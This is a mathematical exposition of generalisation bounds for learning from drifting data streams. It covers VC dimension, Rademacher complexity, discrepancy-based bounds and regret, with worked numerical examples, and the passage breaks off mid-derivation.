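# Generalisation bounds for learning from drifting data streams

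## What a generalisation bound says, and where drift breaks the proof

In statistical learning theory, a generalisation bound is a guaranteed upper limit on a predictor's error rate on new cases, given its error rate on the training cases. The standard bounds assume that old and new cases come from one unchanging source. But many sources change. Spammers reword their messages, sensors age, and customers' tastes shift. Data that arrive one after another from a changing source form a drifting stream, and the standard bounds no longer cover the predictor's next case.

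### The setting and its terms

An *example* is a pair of an input $x$ and a label $y$. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes a teacher who wants to use a student's average homework grade, out of 100, to predict whether the student will pass the final exam. The grade is the input, pass or fail is the label, and last year's students supply the training examples. A predictor $h$ assigns a label to every input, for instance "pass" to every grade of at least 55. The *hypothesis class* $H$ is the set of predictors from which the learner chooses. In this example, it contains one predictor for each possible cut-off grade.

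The *loss* is the cost of a single prediction. In classification it is usually the zero-one loss: 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one. The *risk* $R(h)$ is the expected loss of $h$ on a fresh example from a stated distribution $P$, so under the zero-one loss it is simply the probability of an error. Nobody can compute the risk, because nobody knows $P$. What the learner can compute is the *empirical risk*, the average loss on the $m$ training examples:

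$$\hat R(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \ell\big(h(x_t), y_t\big).$$

*Empirical risk minimisation* means choosing the predictor $\hat h$ in $H$ with the lowest empirical risk. Whether this is sensible depends on how far $R(\hat h)$ can lie above $\hat R(\hat h)$, and a generalisation bound limits that gap.

The classical theory assumes that the examples are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that they all come from the same distribution $P$ and none influences another. It makes no other assumptions, so $P$ can be any distribution, including one with wrong labels or overlapping classes (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008, *Statistical Learning Theory*).

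### From one predictor to a thousand

Take a single predictor that someone wrote down before seeing the data. Its losses on the $m$ examples behave like $m$ tosses of a biased coin that lands heads with probability $R(h)$, and the empirical risk is the share of heads. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from its expected value:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat R(h) - R(h)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2\exp(-2m\varepsilon^2).$$

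If we set the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$, we find that the two risks differ by less than $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2m)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $m = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this margin is 0.043. A predictor that erred on 10% of 1,000 examples therefore has a risk below about 14.3%, with 95% confidence.

Empirical risk minimisation violates the condition that the predictor is chosen before the sample is seen, because the learner picks $\hat h$ for doing well on that sample. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after seeing each candidate take one trial shot. With enough poor archers, one will probably hit the bullseye by luck. Suppose 1,000 predictors all guess by independent coin tosses and the sample holds ten examples. Each predictor has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right,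 so the chance that at least one does is about 62%. If one does, the learner will select a predictor with an empirical risk of 0 and a risk of 0.5.

In an extreme example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf, inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the true label is positive from 0.5 upwards. A predictor that memorises the label of every training point and predicts "positive" everywhere else has no training errors, yet it is wrong on half of all new inputs, however large the sample. This can happen because the class of predictors is rich enough to contain a memoriser for every possible sample.

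One remedy is to hold back some examples when choosing $\hat h$. Relative to those examples, $\hat h$ is a fixed predictor, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it again. Seldin warns that this no longer holds once anyone uses the held-back set to choose between candidates, whatever the set is called. The other remedy, called *uniform convergence*, is to bound the gap for every predictor in $H$ at once, so the bound holds however the learner chose.

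For a finite class, uniform convergence follows from the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. With $|H|$ predictors, the chance that any of them has a gap of $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2|H|\exp(-2m\varepsilon^2)$. Solving for the margin as before, as the lecture notes *Theory of Neural Networks* (2024) do, gives

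$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For a thousand predictors and a thousand examples, the margin is 0.073. It depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so making the class a thousand times larger less than doubles the margin.

### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

The teacher's cut-off can be any real number, which makes $|H|$ infinite and the last formula useless. But any two cut-offs between the same neighbouring grades give every student the same label, so we can count labellings instead. The *growth function* $\Pi_H(m)$ is the largest number of different labellings that $H$ can produce on $m$ points. Thresholds produce $m+1$ labellings of $m$ distinct points on a line, one for each place where the cut can fall. Intervals, with positive labels inside and negative ones outside, can pick out any unbroken run of points or none, which makes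 $m(m+1)/2 + 1$ labellings. On a thousand points, thresholds produce 1,001 labellings and intervals produce 500,501, out of roughly $10^{301}$ possible labellings.

A class *shatters* a set of points if it can label them in every possible way. The *VC dimension* $d$, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The class needs to shatter only one set of size $d$, not all of them. A threshold can give a single point either label, but with two points, no threshold can make the lower one positive and the higher one negative, so thresholds have $d = 1$. Intervals can produce all four labellings of two points, but with three points they cannot make the outer two positive and the middle one negative, so intervals have $d = 2$.

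Linear classifiers, which split a $k$-dimensional space with a flat boundary, have $d = k+1$, which is also their number of parameters. The running example will be a linear classifier with nine input features, so $d = 10$, and will use $\delta = 0.05$. VC dimension does not always equal the number of parameters. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* gives the counterexample of sine curves on a line, which have an infinite VC dimension but only one adjustable parameter, the frequency.

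Sauer's lemma connects the two measures. For $m \ge d$,

$$\Pi_H(m) \le \sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i} \le \left(\frac{em}{d}\right)^{d}.$$

For thresholds and intervals, the sum equals the counts above. If the VC dimension is finite, the number of labellings grows at most polynomially in $m$, so its logarithm grows very slowly.

We cannot simply replace $|H|$ with $\Pi_H(m)$ in the union bound, because two predictors that agree on the whole sample can still differ on points outside it, and so have different risks. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem with a *ghost sample*, an imaginary second sample of $m$ examples from the same distribution. If a predictor's empirical risks on two independent samples are close, both are probably close to its true risk. Comparing the two samples involves only $2m$ points, which the class can label in at most $\Pi_H(2m)$ ways. Replacing the unknown true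 risk with the empirical risk on a ghost sample is called *symmetrisation*.

### Rademacher complexity and the full bound

A second way of measuring a class usually gives sharper results, because it takes account of the distribution of the inputs. Attach to each input $x_t$ a random sign $\sigma_t$, plus or minus one with equal probability. The *Rademacher complexity* of a class of predictors with values $\pm 1$ is

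$$\mathfrak R_m(H) = \mathbb E\left[\sup_{h\in H}\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^m \sigma_t\,h(x_t)\right],$$

where the supremum can be read as a maximum. It measures how well the class can, on average, fit pure noise. A class that can match every pattern of signs scores 1, and a class with a single predictor scores 0.

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) divides the proof of the resulting bound into concentration, symmetrisation and a reduction to Rademacher complexity. Let $\Phi$ be the largest value of $R(h) - \hat R(h)$ over all $h$ in $H$.

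- **Concentration.** Exchanging one training example for another changes $\Phi$ by at most $1/m$. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function that depends this weakly on each example, then keeps $\Phi$ from exceeding its own expected value by more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2m)}$, with probability at least $1-\delta$.
- **Symmetrisation.** The risk $R(h)$ equals the expected empirical risk on a ghost sample. The expected value of $\Phi$ is therefore no larger than the expected maximum, over $H$, of the difference between the empirical risks on the ghost sample and on the real one.
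- **Reduction.** That difference is a sum of $m$ terms, each of which sets a real example against its ghost partner. Since the partners have the same distribution, swapping them changes nothing on average, and a swap just reverses the sign of the term. So random signs can go in front of the terms for free. Separating the two samples then leaves twice the Rademacher complexity of the *losses*, and for the zero-one loss this equals $\mathfrak R_m(H)$.

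Two more inequalities turn the result into something one can calculate. Massart's lemma gives $\mathfrak R_m(H) \le \sqrt{2\ln \Pi_H(m)/m}$, and Sauer's lemma bounds the growth function. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $H$ then satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(em/d)}{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The table shows the margin above the empirical risk at $\delta = 0.05$, with all constants and logarithms in place.

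| Class | $m$ = 1,000 | $m$ = 10,000 | $m$ = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One predictor, fixed in advance | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 predictors | 0.073 | 0.023 | 0.007 |
| Infinite class, $d = 10$ | 0.374 | 0.138 | 0.049 |

(The first two rows limit the gap in both directions and the last row only in the direction that matters, but this affects the figures by less than 0.005.)

The margin grows much more between a thousand predictors and an infinite class than between one predictor and a thousand. Part of that growth comes from the proof rather than the class. *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* also gives a bound that uses the growth function directly, without Rademacher complexity. For $d = 10$ and $m = 1{,}000$, its margin is 0.73, about twice that of the Rademacher bound for the same learner and data. Without the theorem's constants and logarithms, the complexity term is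 $\sqrt{d/m} = 0.1$. This figure is not a guarantee, but it correctly shows that four times the data halves the term. No algorithm can avoid this rate altogether, because the same chapter proves that for every learning algorithm there is some distribution on which, with probability at least 1/64, it does worse than the best predictor in the class by more than $\sqrt{d/(320m)}$.

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes the theory as relating four quantities: VC dimension, sample size, accuracy and confidence. A lower VC dimension allows a smaller sample, better accuracy or higher confidence. The distribution is not one of these quantities, so the bound holds for all distributions but tends to be loose for any particular one.

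### What the guarantee covers

The failure probability $\delta$ refers to the draw of the training sample. If a thousand teams each draw their own sample from $P$ and compute the bound with $\delta = 0.05$, on average at most 50 of them will get a false bound because their samples were misleading, and no team can tell from its own data whether it is one of them. The probability of an error on the next example is the risk, not $\delta$. At $m = 1{,}000$, lowering $\delta$ from one in twenty to one in a million loosens the bound only a little, raising its last term from 0.039 to 0.083.

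A small gap between risk and empirical risk does not make a predictor good. A rule that errs on 40% of the training examples and on 41% of new ones generalises very well and is of little use. To see where error comes from, let $h^*$ be the predictor in $H$ with the lowest risk and let $R_{\min}$ be the lowest risk that any predictor could have. This need not be zero. If every input carries a positive label with probability 0.9, even the ideal predictor errs one time in ten. Then

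$$R(\hat h) - R_{\min} = \underbrace{R(\hat h) - R(h^*)}_{\text{statistical error}} + \underbrace{R(h^*) - R_{\min}}_{\text{approximation error}}.$$

The *approximation error* is the lowest risk in the class minus the lowest risk of any predictor, and no amount of data reduces it. The *statistical error* (often called "estimation error") is the *excess risk* of $\hat h$, which is its risk minus the lowest risk in the class. It comes from judging predictors on finitely many examples. A richer class lowers the approximation error and usually raises the statistical error.

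Uniform convergence bounds the statistical error. $R(\hat h)$ exceeds $\hat R(\hat h)$ by at most the largest gap between risk and empirical risk in the class. $\hat R(\hat h)$ is at most $\hat R(h^*)$, because $\hat h$ has the lowest empirical risk. $\hat R(h^*)$ exceeds $R(h^*)$ by at most the same gap. The excess risk is therefore at most twice that gap. For the class of a thousand predictors and a thousand examples, this bound is 0.146.

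### When every example has its own distribution

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf list a fixed $P$ among the assumptions of the standard theory and note that time series violate this assumption. On a drifting stream, example $t$ comes from its own distribution $P_t$, and $R_t(h)$ is the risk of $h$ under $P_t$. After example $T$, the learner trains on the $m$ most recent examples, called the *window*, and then predicts example $T+1$.

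The joint distribution of inputs and labels can change in two ways, which may occur together. In *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning with Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) distinguish *virtual drift*, in which only the distribution of the inputs changes, from *real drift*, in which the probability of each label given the input changes. If this year's students have lower homework grades but a student with a grade of 60 is as likely to pass the exam as before, the drift is virtual. It is real if the exam has become harder, so that a grade of 60 no longer predicts a pass.

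Virtual drift can change which predictor in a restricted class is best, though it is often harmless for a class flexible enough to contain the right answer everywhere. Suppose that a drug works at doses between 30 and 70 milligrams, and that each predictor in the class predicts success above some threshold dose and failure below it. While doses are spread evenly between 0 and 60, the threshold at 30 makes no errors. If doctors later give doses spread evenly between 50 and 100, the same threshold is wrong for every dose above 70, or 60% of patients. The best predictor in the class now predicts failure at every dose and is wrong for 40%. The drug still works at the same doses, but the approximation error of the class has risen from 0 to 0.4 because the inputs moved to a region where no threshold fits. Hinder and colleagues prove more generally that virtual drift alone never forces a change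 of model for nearest-neighbour methods or decision trees, but can do so for linear regression and support vector machines.

Theorists have also made different assumptions about how data changes and how fast. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) credits the earliest work on the batch problem to Helmbold and Long, who kept the distribution of inputs fixed and let the target rule drift. Bartlett then allowed the whole joint distribution to change, provided that consecutive distributions differ by at most a fixed amount $\Delta$, the *drift rate*. Others allow changes of any size as long as they are rare.

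Most of the i.i.d. proof still holds under drift, provided that the examples remain independent. (On many streams they do not, and dependent examples carry less information than the same number of independent ones.) Hoeffding's inequality, as stated by Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024), requires the variables to be independent and bounded, but not identically distributed. Mohri and Muñoz Medina note that McDiarmid's inequality does not require identical distributions either. The union bound holds for any events. The growth function, the VC dimension and the lemmas of Sauer and Massart concern the labellings of a given set of points, wherever the points came from.

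Symmetrisation still works under drift if the ghost of each example $t$ is also drawn from $P_t$. The proof only swaps an example with its own ghost, and those two are interchangeable even though example 1 and example 1,000 are not. The Rademacher complexity then becomes an average over samples in which each example has its own distribution. Mohri and Muñoz Medina define it that way for drift, and *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) uses the same general definition in its summary of the classical results.

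What fails is an identity so plain that the i.i.d. proof hardly mentions it: that the expected empirical risk of $h$ is the risk of $h$. On a drifting stream the expected empirical risk is the average of the past risks,

$$\bar R(h) = \frac1m\sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T} R_t(h),$$

and every surviving step of the proof is a statement about $\bar R(h)$. The risk that the learner will face is $R_{T+1}(h)$. Between the two lies the difference $R_{T+1}(h) - \bar R(h)$, and no inequality about sampling can limit it, because it has nothing to do with sampling. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, split the total accordingly into a statistical error, which measures how well the window represents the average past distribution, and a *drift error*, which measures how far that average lies from the current distribution. Limiting the drift error takes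 an assumption or a measurement of how much risks can change. The usual yardstick is the *discrepancy*, the largest difference in risk between two distributions over all predictors in the class.

Drift can make the empirical risk misleading even for a single fixed predictor. If its risk starts at 0 and rises by $\Delta = 0.0001$ at each step, as it would if the labels slowly reversed their meaning, the average past risk after 10,000 examples is 0.50. Hoeffding's inequality places the empirical risk within 0.014 of that average with 95% confidence, yet the predictor is certain to be wrong on the next example. If the learner used only the last 1,000 examples, the average past risk would be 0.95, only 0.05 below the predictor's current risk, but the sampling margin would grow from 0.014 to 0.043. Mohri and Muñoz Medina accordingly caution against expecting a bound under drift to fall to zero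 as the sample grows.

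## Deciding which error the guarantee should cover

Theorems about drifting streams bound several different quantities under similar names. On the same stream, with the same learner, one of these quantities can be 0 while another is 0.5. So we need to know which error a bound limits before we trust it or compare it with another.

### The next step, with and without the history

If the examples are independent, the past adds nothing to what $P_{T+1}$ already determines about the next example, so each predictor has just one next-step risk. If they are dependent, it has two. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, distinguish the risk given the history that the learner actually saw,

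$$R_{T+1}(h \mid \text{history}) = \mathbb E\big[\ell(h(x_{T+1}), y_{T+1}) \,\big|\, (x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_T,y_T)\big],$$

from the *marginal* risk $R_{T+1}(h)$, which averages this quantity over all the histories that could have occurred. They bound the first.

Suppose that half of all days are rainy and that each day's weather repeats the previous day's with probability 0.9. The predictor "always rain" has a marginal risk of 0.5. Its risk given the history is 0.1 after a rainy day and 0.9 after a dry one.

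In a more extreme case, a coin tossed once before the stream begins sets every label to 1 if it lands heads and to 0 if it lands tails. Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, use this stream to show how dependence can persist. Before the toss, each label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so every predictor has a marginal risk of 0.5 at every step. The marginal distributions never change, so there is no drift. Yet the first label reveals the toss, and from then on the predictor "always 1" has a conditional risk, given the history, of 0 after heads and 1 after tails. Its empirical risk equals this conditional risk, so it differs from the marginal risk by 0.5 however many examples the learner collects. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't rule out this gap, even for a single predictor fixed in advance, because it requires independent examples.

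Shalizi and Kontorovich prefer a third target, the long-run average risk on the particular stream that the learner is observing. On the coin stream this equals the risk given the history, but for the weather it is 0.5, since rainy and dry days are equally common in the long run. They object that the risk given the history keeps changing, so whether empirical risk minimisation achieves a low value of it depends on rather arbitrary details of the process. Their target also makes mixtures easy to handle. If some number of examples is enough for every process in a collection, it is still enough when one of those processes is picked at random at the start. But a long-run average is less useful under drift, because it includes distributions from the distant future, while the learner has to predict the next example.

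### Risk, excess risk and regret

A low excess risk does not imply a low risk. After doses rise in the earlier drug example, a learner that finds the best predictor in the class has an excess risk of 0 but a risk of 0.4.

Hanneke and Yang (2015), in *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes*, add up the excess over the whole stream. If $\hat h_t$ is the predictor learned from the examples before step $t$, their *cumulative excess risk* is

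$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\big[\ell(\hat h_t(x_t), y_t)\big] - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\min_{h\in H} R_t(h).$$

The comparison predictor may change at every step, but it must be the best one under the marginal distribution $P_t$, chosen without seeing any data. If the total excess error over $T$ predictions grows *sublinearly* (more slowly than $T$), the average excess per prediction tends to zero. The total does not depend on when the errors occur, so a hundred excess mistakes in 10,000 predictions could be a steady 1% or could all come in a row after an abrupt change.

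*Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1994) uses an older criterion, which applies to each late step separately. Inputs come from one fixed distribution, a target function in $H$ labels them, and consecutive targets disagree on a random input with probability at most $\Delta$. A learner *tracks* the class with accuracy $\varepsilon$ if, from some step onwards, its probability of a mistake is at most $\varepsilon$ at every step, for every input distribution and every permitted sequence of targets. At each step the current target makes no mistakes (the *realisable* case), so risk and excess risk coincide. The probability of a mistake is taken over both the training data and the next example, so a learner that has risk 0.5 on one training sample in ten, and 0 on the rest, meets the criterion for $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

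*Regret*, the usual measure in online learning, compares losses on the observed sequence and needs no distribution. Static regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight. If the label is 1 for 500 steps and then 0 for 500 steps, the best constant predictor makes 500 mistakes, so a learner that also makes 500 has a static regret of zero. Dynamic regret lets the comparison predictor change over time. A predictor that switches from 1 to 0 after step 500 makes no mistakes, so the same learner has a dynamic regret of 500 against it.

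The table shows these measures for the coin stream. The learner guesses at random at the first step and then repeats the last label it saw.

| Quantity | Compared with | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk at step 1,000 | nothing | 0.5 |
| Risk at step 1,000 given the history | nothing | 0 |
| Probability of a mistake at step 1,000 (tracking) | nothing | 0 |
| Cumulative excess risk over 1,000 steps | best predictor chosen before the toss | −499.5 |
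| Expected static regret over 1,000 steps | best predictor in hindsight | 0.5 |

The cumulative excess risk is negative because the learner sees the result of the toss and the predictors it is compared with do not. Each comparison predictor is wrong with probability 0.5 at every step, whereas the learner can be wrong only once.

### What no learner can guarantee

Now suppose someone tosses the coin again before every example. Helmbold and Long point out that no algorithm can then expect to be right more than half the time. The marginal distributions are the same as in the previous stream, where one example was enough for perfect prediction. So the marginal distributions alone do not determine whether learning is possible.

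The same obstacle exists without any randomness in the target. Suppose two streams are identical up to step $T$, but at step $T+1$ every label is 1 on the first stream and 0 on the second. The learner has seen the same data in both cases, so it uses the same predictor. That predictor's risks on the two streams add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. More data cannot help, because it would be the same on both streams. Any guarantee below 0.5 that covers both streams is therefore false, and a useful guarantee needs an assumption that excludes one of them. A small drift rate is one such assumption. If no predictor's risk can change by more than 0.0001 per step, the risk of always predicting 1 cannot go from 0 to 1 in a single step.

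If drift never stops, the expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to $T$, even when the drift is slow. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) shows this with inputs spread evenly around a circle and a straight line through the centre that separates the two labels. Before each example, the line turns by an angle of $\pi\Delta$, clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability, which changes the labels of a share $\Delta$ of the inputs. The two possible new lines disagree on a share $2\Delta$ of the inputs, and there the learner can only guess, even if it knew the old line perfectly. It therefore errs with probability at least $\Delta$ at every step. For $\Delta = 0.0001$, the line turns by only 0.018 degrees at a time, but the learner makes at least 100 mistakes per million predictions on average. Since this bound holds on average over the random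 turns, for any given algorithm some fixed sequence of turns causes at least as many expected mistakes.

For this class, Hanneke and colleagues prove that a learner can guarantee a sublinear number of mistakes if and only if the sum of the drift rates $\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_T$ is sublinear. The individual changes need not be small. If the target changes completely, but only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it changes 1,000 times in the first million steps, and the average number of mistakes per prediction still tends to zero.

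The circle argument shows that mistakes must keep accumulating, but tracking can be much harder than it suggests. For linear classifiers, Helmbold and Long prove that no algorithm can track with accuracy $\varepsilon$ if the drift rate exceeds a constant times $\varepsilon^2/d$. The achievable error is therefore at least of order $\sqrt{d\Delta}$, which is about 0.03 in the running example if constants are set to 1.

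### Whether past performance predicts the next step

Someone who already has a learner in use may have a different question: is its recorded error rate a good guide to how it will do once the distribution has moved on? Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, bounds this gap. Let $h_t$ be the predictor in use at step $t$, which the learner fixes before it sees example $t$. The recorded loss and the next-step loss are

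$$\hat L_T = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(h_t(x_t),y_t), \qquad L_T^{+} = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_{t+1}(h_t),$$

where $R_{t+1}$ now stands for the risk given the history. Adding and subtracting $R_t(h_t)$ gives

$$|\hat L_T - L_T^{+}| \le \left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\ell(h_t(x_t),y_t)-R_t(h_t)\big)\right| + \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big|R_{t+1}(h_t)-R_t(h_t)\big|.$$

The first term is sampling error. Each of its summands has mean zero given the past, so their average shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ even if the examples are dependent and the learner keeps updating its predictor. The VC dimension does not appear because the learner fixes each predictor before seeing its test example. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected value of this term is at most about $1.25/\sqrt T$.

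The second term is the average change in risk over a single step. Zaichyk bounds it by a constant times $C_T/T$, where $C_T$ is a budget for the total movement of the distribution. The unit is the Fisher–Rao distance, under which a small change counts for more the easier it is to detect from data. In expectation, the whole gap is then of order

$$T^{-1/2} + \frac{C_T}{T}.$$

(There is also a remainder that grows with the square of the learner's actions. The rate holds when the sum of these remainders is at most proportional to the budget.)

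In the running example, if each predictor's risk changes by at most $\Delta = 0.0001$ per step, the second term of the decomposition is at most 0.0001 for every $T$. The bound on the sampling term is 0.0125 after 10,000 steps and takes about 157 million steps to fall to 0.0001.

The result also covers learners that change their own data. A recommender system, for instance, learns from users' responses, but what it shows them can alter their tastes and so their later responses. Zaichyk splits the budget accordingly:

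$$C_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(d_t + \alpha\kappa_t).$$

Here $d_t$ is the movement that would have happened anyway, $\kappa_t$ is the movement that the learner's action causes, and $\alpha$ is a constant that puts the two on the same scale. The sampling argument still works because the history fixes both the predictor and the distribution before the next example arrives. Earlier research on this kind of feedback, known as *performative prediction*, is mostly about when the learner and its environment settle into an equilibrium. Zaichyk's bound does not require an equilibrium. It implies that a learner that reacts quickly to new data may make its own record less reliable if its reactions speed up the movement.

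Zaichyk also proves that the rate cannot be improved in general, using an outcome $z$ that is either $+1$ or $-1$. The mean of $z$ alternates between 0 and $\sin\delta$ for a small number $\delta$, and the two predictors have losses $1/2 + z/4$ and $1/2 - z/4$. At each step the learner uses the predictor whose risk is about to rise. With $\delta = 0.1$, the expected recorded loss is 0.4875 and the expected next-step loss is 0.5125, and a longer record does not close this gap. The construction yields a gap of at least $C_T/(8\alpha T)$, and sampling error on a stream without drift accounts for the $T^{-1/2}$ term.

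According to another theorem in the paper, an effect of this size can be impossible to recover from the realised stream. This can be true only if the record is limited, for example to the losses as they occurred. A learner that stores its predictors and examples can test each $h_t$ on example $t+1$. The average of those losses estimates $L_T^{+}$ with ordinary sampling error, and would be about 0.5125 in the example above.

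The experiments support the general form of the bound. In the simplest, the learner estimated the mean of a five-dimensional normal distribution over 2,000 steps, with outside drift, feedback, both or neither. The average one-step change in risk was close to a linear function of $C_T/T$ ($R^2 \approx 0.97$), with $\alpha$ fitted at 2.89. Zaichyk then trained a small neural network on streams of 800 to 6,400 steps. A linear model of the gap, fitted without the longest streams, had an $R^2$ of about 0.81 and gave an $\alpha$ of 2.67. With that $\alpha$, the relationship was also roughly linear on the longest streams. Because $\alpha$ was fitted to data in both experiments, the results test whether the two kinds of movement add up as predicted, but not how tight the bound is.

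The last experiment used a model to predict unit price from real sales records, but simulated the feedback by altering the records in response to the predictions. Stronger feedback increased both the one-step changes in risk and the gap. Movement in the model's outputs alone had a rank correlation of only 0.27 with the changes in risk. Measures that also included variables such as order quantity had rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.64.

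### Why this does not make learning easier

Hanneke and Yang give an average excess risk of order $(d\Delta)^{1/3}$ for learning from independent examples under a constant drift rate. With unit constants, this is 0.1 in the running example, a thousand times Zaichyk's drift term. The results are compatible because they bound different errors.

To choose a good predictor, a learner has to compare all the candidates in its class on the same examples. That takes a long window, and the oldest examples in it are many steps out of date. Zaichyk's bound instead compares the loss of whichever predictors the learner used with each one's risk a single step later, so drift enters one step at a time. For example, if a predictor guesses at random, its recorded error rate and next-step risk are both close to 0.5, so the gap between them is tiny, although its excess risk may be as high as 0.5.

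A small gap also doesn't show that the learner's newest predictor is accurate. Both $\hat L_T$ and $L_T^{+}$ are averages over all $T$ steps, so a bad final update hardly affects either. After 10,000 steps with a recorded error rate of 5%, the learner could switch to a predictor that is always wrong, and the next-step average would rise by only about 0.0001.

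## Deriving the bound for independent examples

A learner whose newest predictor must be accurate needs a bound on the next-step risk $R_{T+1}(h)$ that holds for every $h$ in the class, so that it covers whichever one the learner picks. Mohri and Muñoz Medina derive such a bound for independent examples. Their proof follows the i.i.d. proof except at the step that fails under drift, where they use the discrepancy.

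### Discrepancy

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over examples, let $R_P(h)$ and $R_Q(h)$ be the risks of $h$ under each. The discrepancy between them is

$$\mathrm{disc}(P,Q) = \sup_{h\in H}\big|R_P(h)-R_Q(h)\big|.$$

In the earlier drug example, the change in doses raises the risk of the threshold at 30 milligrams from 0 to 0.6. No other threshold's risk changes by more, so the discrepancy is 0.6. The discrepancy depends on the class as well as the data. If the class contained only the predictor "failure at every dose", whose risk goes from 0.5 to 0.4, the discrepancy between the same two distributions would be 0.1.

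The proof needs the triangle inequality, $\mathrm{disc}(P,S) \le \mathrm{disc}(P,Q) + \mathrm{disc}(Q,S)$, which holds because each predictor's change in risk from $P$ to $S$ is the sum of its changes from $P$ to $Q$ and from $Q$ to $S$. Two different distributions have discrepancy 0 if every predictor in the class has the same risk under both. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Under the zero-one loss, the discrepancy never exceeds this distance, because the risk of $h$ is the probability of the event that $h$ makes an error.

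### The proof

The learner trains on the last $m$ examples, so every sum over $t$ below runs from $T-m+1$ to $T$. As in the i.i.d. proof, consider the largest amount by which the risk exceeds the empirical risk, but now use the risk at the next step:

$$\Phi = \sup_{h\in H}\big(R_{T+1}(h)-\hat R(h)\big).$$

*McDiarmid's inequality.* Since $R_{T+1}(h)$ does not depend on the sample, exchanging one training example still changes $\Phi$ by at most $1/m$. So, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

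$$\Phi \le \mathbb E[\Phi] + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

*Adding and subtracting the average past risk.* Inserting $\bar R(h)$ with both signs changes nothing, and the maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima. Hence

$$\mathbb E[\Phi] \le \sup_{h\in H}\big(R_{T+1}(h)-\bar R(h)\big) + \mathbb E\Big[\sup_{h\in H}\big(\bar R(h)-\hat R(h)\big)\Big].$$

The first supremum needs no expectation, because it contains only true risks and nothing in it is random.

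*Discrepancy.* Since $\bar R(h)$ is an average of past risks, the first supremum is

$$\sup_{h\in H}\frac1m\sum_t\big(R_{T+1}(h)-R_t(h)\big) \le \frac1m\sum_t \mathrm{disc}(P_t,P_{T+1}).$$

We draw each ghost example from the same distribution as the example it is paired with. Symmetrisation then shows, as before, that the expected value of the second supremum is at most $\mathfrak R_m(H)$ for the zero-one loss.

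Together, these steps show that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$R_{T+1}(h) \le \underbrace{\hat R(h)}_{\text{empirical risk}} + \underbrace{\mathfrak R_m(H)}_{\text{complexity}} + \underbrace{\frac1m\sum_t \mathrm{disc}(P_t,P_{T+1})}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

The complexity and confidence terms together bound the statistical error. Without drift, the third term is zero and the i.i.d. bound remains. (For other losses with values between 0 and $M$, the complexity term is twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses, and the confidence term has a factor of $M$.)

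The drift term can exceed the drift error. Suppose the class contains only the predictors "always 1" and "always 0", and the probability of label 1 alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 over an even number of past steps but will be 0.5 at the next step. Each predictor then has an average past risk of 0.5, the same as its next-step risk, so the drift error is zero. But every past distribution has a discrepancy of 0.1 from the next one, so the drift term is 0.1. Mazzetto and Upfal order the usual upper bounds on the drift error from sharpest to loosest: the average discrepancy over the window, the largest discrepancy in the window, and the sum of all the one-step discrepancies. Each bound requires less knowledge of the stream than the one before.

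On some streams the drift term cannot be smaller. If all the training examples come from one distribution and the next example comes from another, the drift term is the discrepancy between the two distributions. By definition, some predictor's risk changes by that amount or arbitrarily close to it.

### From risk to excess risk

A bound on the excess risk follows in the same three steps as in the i.i.d. case. Let $\hat h$ be the predictor with the lowest empirical risk on the window, and let $h^*$ now be the predictor in $H$ with the lowest risk at step $T+1$. The excess risk is

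$$\big[R_{T+1}(\hat h)-\hat R(\hat h)\big] + \big[\hat R(\hat h)-\hat R(h^*)\big] + \big[\hat R(h^*)-R_{T+1}(h^*)\big].$$

The middle bracket is again at most zero. The theorem above limits the bracket for $\hat h$. The same proof with the signs reversed limits the bracket for $h^*$, and this is why the definition of discrepancy needs the absolute value. Allowing each of the two bounds to fail with probability $\delta/2$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

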